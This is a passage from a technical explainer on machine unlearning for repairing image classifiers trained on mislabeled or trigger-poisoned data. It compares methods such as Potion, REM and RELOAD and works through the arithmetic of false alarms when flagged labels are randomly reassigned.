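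Goel and colleagues suggest that the network stores the trigger in a few weights but spreads the confusion over many. A few weights had importance ratios as high as 800 in the trigger test, while none reached 200 in the confusion test. If the confusion is spread this way, shrinking enough weights to remove it also removes knowledge of real cats and dogs.

The comparison shows only a correlation, but later results from Schoepf and colleagues are consistent with it. They tested Potion, an extension of SSD that keeps adding weights to the selection until the model stops giving the flagged images their old labels. Potion worked against triggers, but on less uniform errors it had to change so many weights that it ruined the model.

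### How far a missed error spreads

Schoepf and colleagues describe a corruption by its discovery rate and its regularity, which is how much the corrupted examples resemble one another. One way to measure regularity is to train models on some of the corrupted examples and check how often they predict the wrong label given to a corrupted example they haven't seen. Random wrong labels have low regularity, cat–dog swaps have medium regularity, and a planted trigger has high regularity.

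A missed image with a random wrong label mostly harms the model's answer for that one image, because the error has no pattern that the model can apply to others. This fits Santana and Cordeiro's finding that accuracy under symmetric noise rose steadily with the share of errors unlearned. A few missed trigger images, however, are enough to teach the model a pattern, which it then applies to every image with the trigger.

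The experimenters in these tests chose at random which cat and dog images to mislabel, but real mistakes may follow a pattern. If mislabeled cats tend to have long muzzles, for example, a few dozen missed ones could affect the model's answers for new cats with long muzzles.

### REM: moving the error into spare neurons

REM (redirection for erasing memory) accepts that the retain set still contains errors. It gives the network somewhere else to store them, then deletes that part:

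1. Add spare neurons with random weights to the network's layers.
2. Train the original part on the forget set to raise the loss on the given labels, until fewer than 20% of the flagged images still get those labels. This step leaves out the retain set, so the missed errors can't bring the wrong answers back.
3. Train the whole network on all the training data, including the flagged images with their wrong labels. Each image passes through all the original neurons and a random 20% of the spare ones. The flagged images all share one such selection. At the same time, keep raising their loss in the original part.
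4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to ten passes, then delete the spare neurons.

Step 3 is unusual because it deliberately trains on known errors. Training discourages the original part of the network from predicting "dog" for the flagged cats, so the network has to fit that label through the spare neurons those cats share. A missed cat labeled "dog" has its own random selection of spare neurons, which includes about a fifth of the shared ones, so the shared neurons can fit part of that error too.

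For step 2, Schoepf and colleagues use negative preference optimization (NPO), a method from language models that avoids the runaway steps of gradient ascent. If $\ell$ is the current loss on the given label and $\ell_0$ is the loss before unlearning, their version for a single image amounts to increasing:

$$2\log\left(1 + \frac{\ell}{\ell_0}\right)$$

For the mislabeled cat that starts at 90% dog, the first step of size 1 lowers the dog logit by 0.95, compared with 0.10 for plain ascent. Once "dog" has fallen to 1%, a step lowers the logit by 0.42, compared with 0.99. The correction therefore shrinks as the model stops needing it.

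Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over ten discovery rates and all three levels of regularity. "Healed" is the share of corrupted training images that the model assigns to their true class. Test accuracy is for the half-size network, which has half as many channels per layer as the full-size one. Time is relative to the original training.

| Model | Healed, half-size network | Healed, full-size network | Test accuracy | Time |
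| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 35.3% | 15.2% | 89.9% | – |
| Retrained | 53.6% | 44.1% | 90.5% | about 100% |
| Bad Teacher | 46.2% | 31.2% | 90.2% | 24.7% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 27.0% | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 46.8% | 53.1% | 9.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 52.0% | 87.0% | 0.2% |
| REM | 81.2% | 65.4% | 90.5% | 10.7% |

REM healed the most images on both networks without lowering test accuracy. After REM, the full-size network, which has more room to memorize errors, still misclassified about a third of the corrupted images, compared with a fifth for the smaller network.

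On average, gradient ascent healed more images than retraining did, which is better than its reputation would suggest. It doesn't use the retain set, so it can't relearn the missed errors, and the experimenters stopped it at the same 20% limit as REM, before it could diverge. Its results varied widely, though, and were poor on the less regular errors.

When Schoepf and colleagues replaced REM's redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set and kept the rest, the half-size network still healed 77.3% of the images, compared with 64.8% for NPO alone. Most of REM's gain over NPO therefore came from alternating between removal and repair, and redirection added about 4 points.

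REM's lead was smaller with a vision transformer on photographs of house numbers, where it healed 84.7% of the corrupted images and gradient ascent healed 80.3%. REM also needs the full training set and enough memory for the enlarged network. The published scores don't show which wrong classes the model assigned to the unhealed images, so they can't rule out new systematic misclassifications.

Developers can also set aside neurons before training starts. Example-tied dropout gives each training image its own small group of neurons, which developers switch off after training. This alone healed 57.0% of the corrupted images without a list of errors, but it lowered test accuracy by about 2 points. It also failed against the trigger, because a pattern shared by many images ends up in the neurons that all images share.

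### RELOAD: resetting weights

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD, which is designed for organizations that want to delete people's data immediately and unlearn it later. Developers save the total gradient $g$ over all the training data at the end of training. RELOAD then needs only $g$ and the retain set, not the forget set.

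1. Compute the total gradient on the retain set, $g_r$. Gradients add up over examples, so the forget set's gradient is $g_f = g - g_r$.
2. Take one step of gradient ascent along $g_f$.
3. Give each weight a "knowledge value", where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$k_i = \frac{|g_{f,i}| + \epsilon}{|g_i| + \epsilon}$$

4. Reset the weights with the lowest values to new random ones.
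5. Fine-tune the network on the retain set until it converges.

RELOAD resets the weights with the smallest relative gradients on the forget set, whereas SalUn changes the weights with the largest gradients. Newatia and colleagues reason that a small gradient means the weight already fits the flagged images closely. But a weight unrelated to those images also has a small gradient, so the reset may also erase useful knowledge.

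They repeated the tests by Goel and colleagues. RELOAD corrected the affected classes better than the other methods in most experiments, including when developers had found only 10% of the errors. They published these results as curves, but gave exact figures for the effect on other predictions. The table shows the change in retain accuracy in the Interclass Confusion test, in percentage points, averaged over the discovery rates. The CIFAR-100 version uses the same design with two kinds of tree, maples and oaks.

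| Dataset and number of swapped labels | Retraining | Fine-tuning | RELOAD | RELOAD with corrected labels added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | +0.82 | +0.16 | −0.20 | −5.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | +1.14 | +0.59 | −2.18 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | +0.95 | +0.49 | −1.14 | −3.02 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | +1.29 | +0.63 | −4.45 | −30.63 |
| CIFAR-100, 250 | +0.99 | +0.46 | −5.21 | −22.25 |
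| CIFAR-100, 500 | +1.13 | +0.53 | −4.93 | −26.35 |

Without corrected labels, RELOAD took between 14% and 40% as long as retraining. It lowered retain accuracy by at most about 2 points on CIFAR-10, which may be acceptable if the repair works, and by 4 to 5 points on CIFAR-100. After trigger attacks, the drop was about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100.

The last column shows the results after the experimenters put the flagged images back into the retain set with their true labels. This should have helped RELOAD, but it didn't. Retraining on the same data raised retain accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, so the corrected labels weren't at fault. Something in RELOAD became unstable. Developers who have the true labels are better off with ordinary fine-tuning.

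CUTS, the method that subtracts the effect of fine-tuning on new corrupted images, doesn't require developers to find the wrong labels, because it never uses the original training data. But they have to know what kind of error to imitate. Mozafari and colleagues note that new images can replace the original ones most easily when the error follows a pattern, as a trigger does. Random wrong labels share no pattern, so methods that unlearn individual memorized images tend to fail when the images are new.

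### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a check of CIFAR-10 flags 1,000 images, 800 mislabeled and 200 correctly labeled. Random relabeling that excludes the given label makes all 200 correct labels wrong and corrects one in nine of the 800 wrong labels, or about 89. The number of correct labels among the flagged images therefore falls from 200 to about 89.

In general, suppose there are $N$ flagged images and $K$ classes, and a share $p$ of the flags are right. Relabeling corrects $Np/(K-1)$ labels on average and spoils $N(1-p)$. It corrects more than it spoils only if:

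$$\frac{p}{K-1} > 1 - p, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With two classes, more than half of the flags must be right. With ten classes, more than 90% must be, and with 100 classes, more than 99%. Including the given label in the draw doesn't change these thresholds, because the draw then keeps correct and wrong labels at the same rate.

| Flags that are right, of 1,000 | Correct labels before | Correct labels after, ten classes |
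| --- | --- | --- |
| 700 | 300 | 78 |
| 800 | 200 | 89 |
| 900 | 100 | 100 |
| 950 | 50 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 111 |

More false alarms are acceptable when the replacement labels are better. If a method always rejects the given label and finds the true one for a share $a$ of the mislabeled images, the threshold is $p > 1/(1+a)$. Random relabeling with ten classes has $a = 1/9$. The gradient method of Li and colleagues proposed the true class for a median of 73% of wrong labels, which would lower the threshold to 58%. A person who looks at the photograph can also decide that "dog" was right, so a false alarm wastes only a few seconds.

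Fine-tuning on the retain set loses a falsely flagged image as a training example but never assigns it a wrong label. REM could do more harm, because it would push the original part of the network away from the image's correct label and store that label in neurons it later deletes.

### From labels to accuracy

This calculation counts labels, but a model's accuracy can change in the opposite direction. Random relabeling usually improved the models that Santana and Cordeiro tested, even though most of the new labels were wrong. The 200 false alarms are also only 0.4% of the training data.

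The effect of the 200 false alarms depends on which images they are. Many automatic checks flag images that the model finds hard to fit, including unusual dogs as well as mislabeled cats. Mozafari and colleagues point out that networks also rely on memorization to learn rare examples. If the false alarms include most of the training images of one unusual breed, losing their labels could make the model misclassify that breed, with little change in overall accuracy.

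None of the work on partial discovery tested false alarms. Goel et al. name them as a complication for future research. Schoepf et al. and Newatia et al. both define the forget set as containing only corrupted examples. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) studies flawed forget sets in language models, but the flaws are incomplete, rewritten or watermarked texts, not texts flagged by mistake.

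In experiments that unlearn correctly labeled images, every image in the forget set is a false alarm, so the results give indirect evidence of the harm false alarms cause. In He and colleagues' long runs of random relabeling, test accuracy stayed close to that of retraining after unlearning 500 of these images, but was several points lower than retraining after unlearning 5,000. A few hundred scattered false alarms may therefore do little damage beyond the flagged images.

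Developers can estimate both kinds of mistake before choosing a method. Suppose they check 100 randomly chosen flagged images and find 80 mislabeled. The standard error is 4 points, so the true share is probably below the 90% threshold for random relabeling. They could then check 1,000 of the 49,000 unflagged images. If 10 are mislabeled, about 490 errors remain in the retain set, and the discovery rate is 800 out of 1,290, or 62%. With only 10 errors in the sample, the real rate could be from about 47% to 77%. At five seconds per image, both checks would take about an hour and a half.
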